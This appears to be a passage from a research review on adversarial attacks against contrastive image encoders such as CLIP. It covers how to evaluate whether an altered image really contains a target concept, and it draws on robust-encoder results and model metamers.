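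No combination of encoder and budget reached the reference level. TeCoA came closest, at 5.24 in an earlier run. But when Yang and Zhou measured the equal blend again on other images, they got 4.65, which three of the 27 results exceed. They reasonably call those three inconclusive. The robust encoders' advantage is much larger than this uncertainty, but its cause is unclear because Yang and Zhou compared finished encoders that differ in more than robustness. They also couldn't confirm which published version of FARE they had used.

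### From text targets to image-only encoders

SimCLR and its relatives have no text encoder, so the correlations from CLIP can't simply be applied to them. The method transfers more easily, because a second photograph could serve as the target and the judge would look for that photograph's class. The blended controls would work unchanged. An untargeted attack has no target to recognise, so a judge could only measure how much of the original content had disappeared. The work described here doesn't include such a test on image-only contrastive encoders.

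Some indirect evidence suggests that similarity would mislead there too. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal activations matched those for a real photograph. When they matched a late layer, people often couldn't recognise the result, whether or not the network had been trained with labels. How well other networks recognised an image was a good predictor of how well people did. An image can therefore match a photograph almost perfectly in one encoder and still be unrecognisable to people and other networks. The comparison with attacks is loose, since these images began as noise and had no perturbation budget.

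Unlike the impersonation test, an evaluation independent of the attacked encoder can show whether the altered image contains anything of the target. This matters for claims that an attack has put a concept into a picture. Downstream-agnostic attacks such as TDAA only need to match the target's representation, so they can make a classifier label an image "dog" even if every other model still classifies it as a cat. If the attacker wants to fool a system built on a known encoder, a low score on the independent evaluation doesn't mean the attack failed, and the attack may even be harder to notice.
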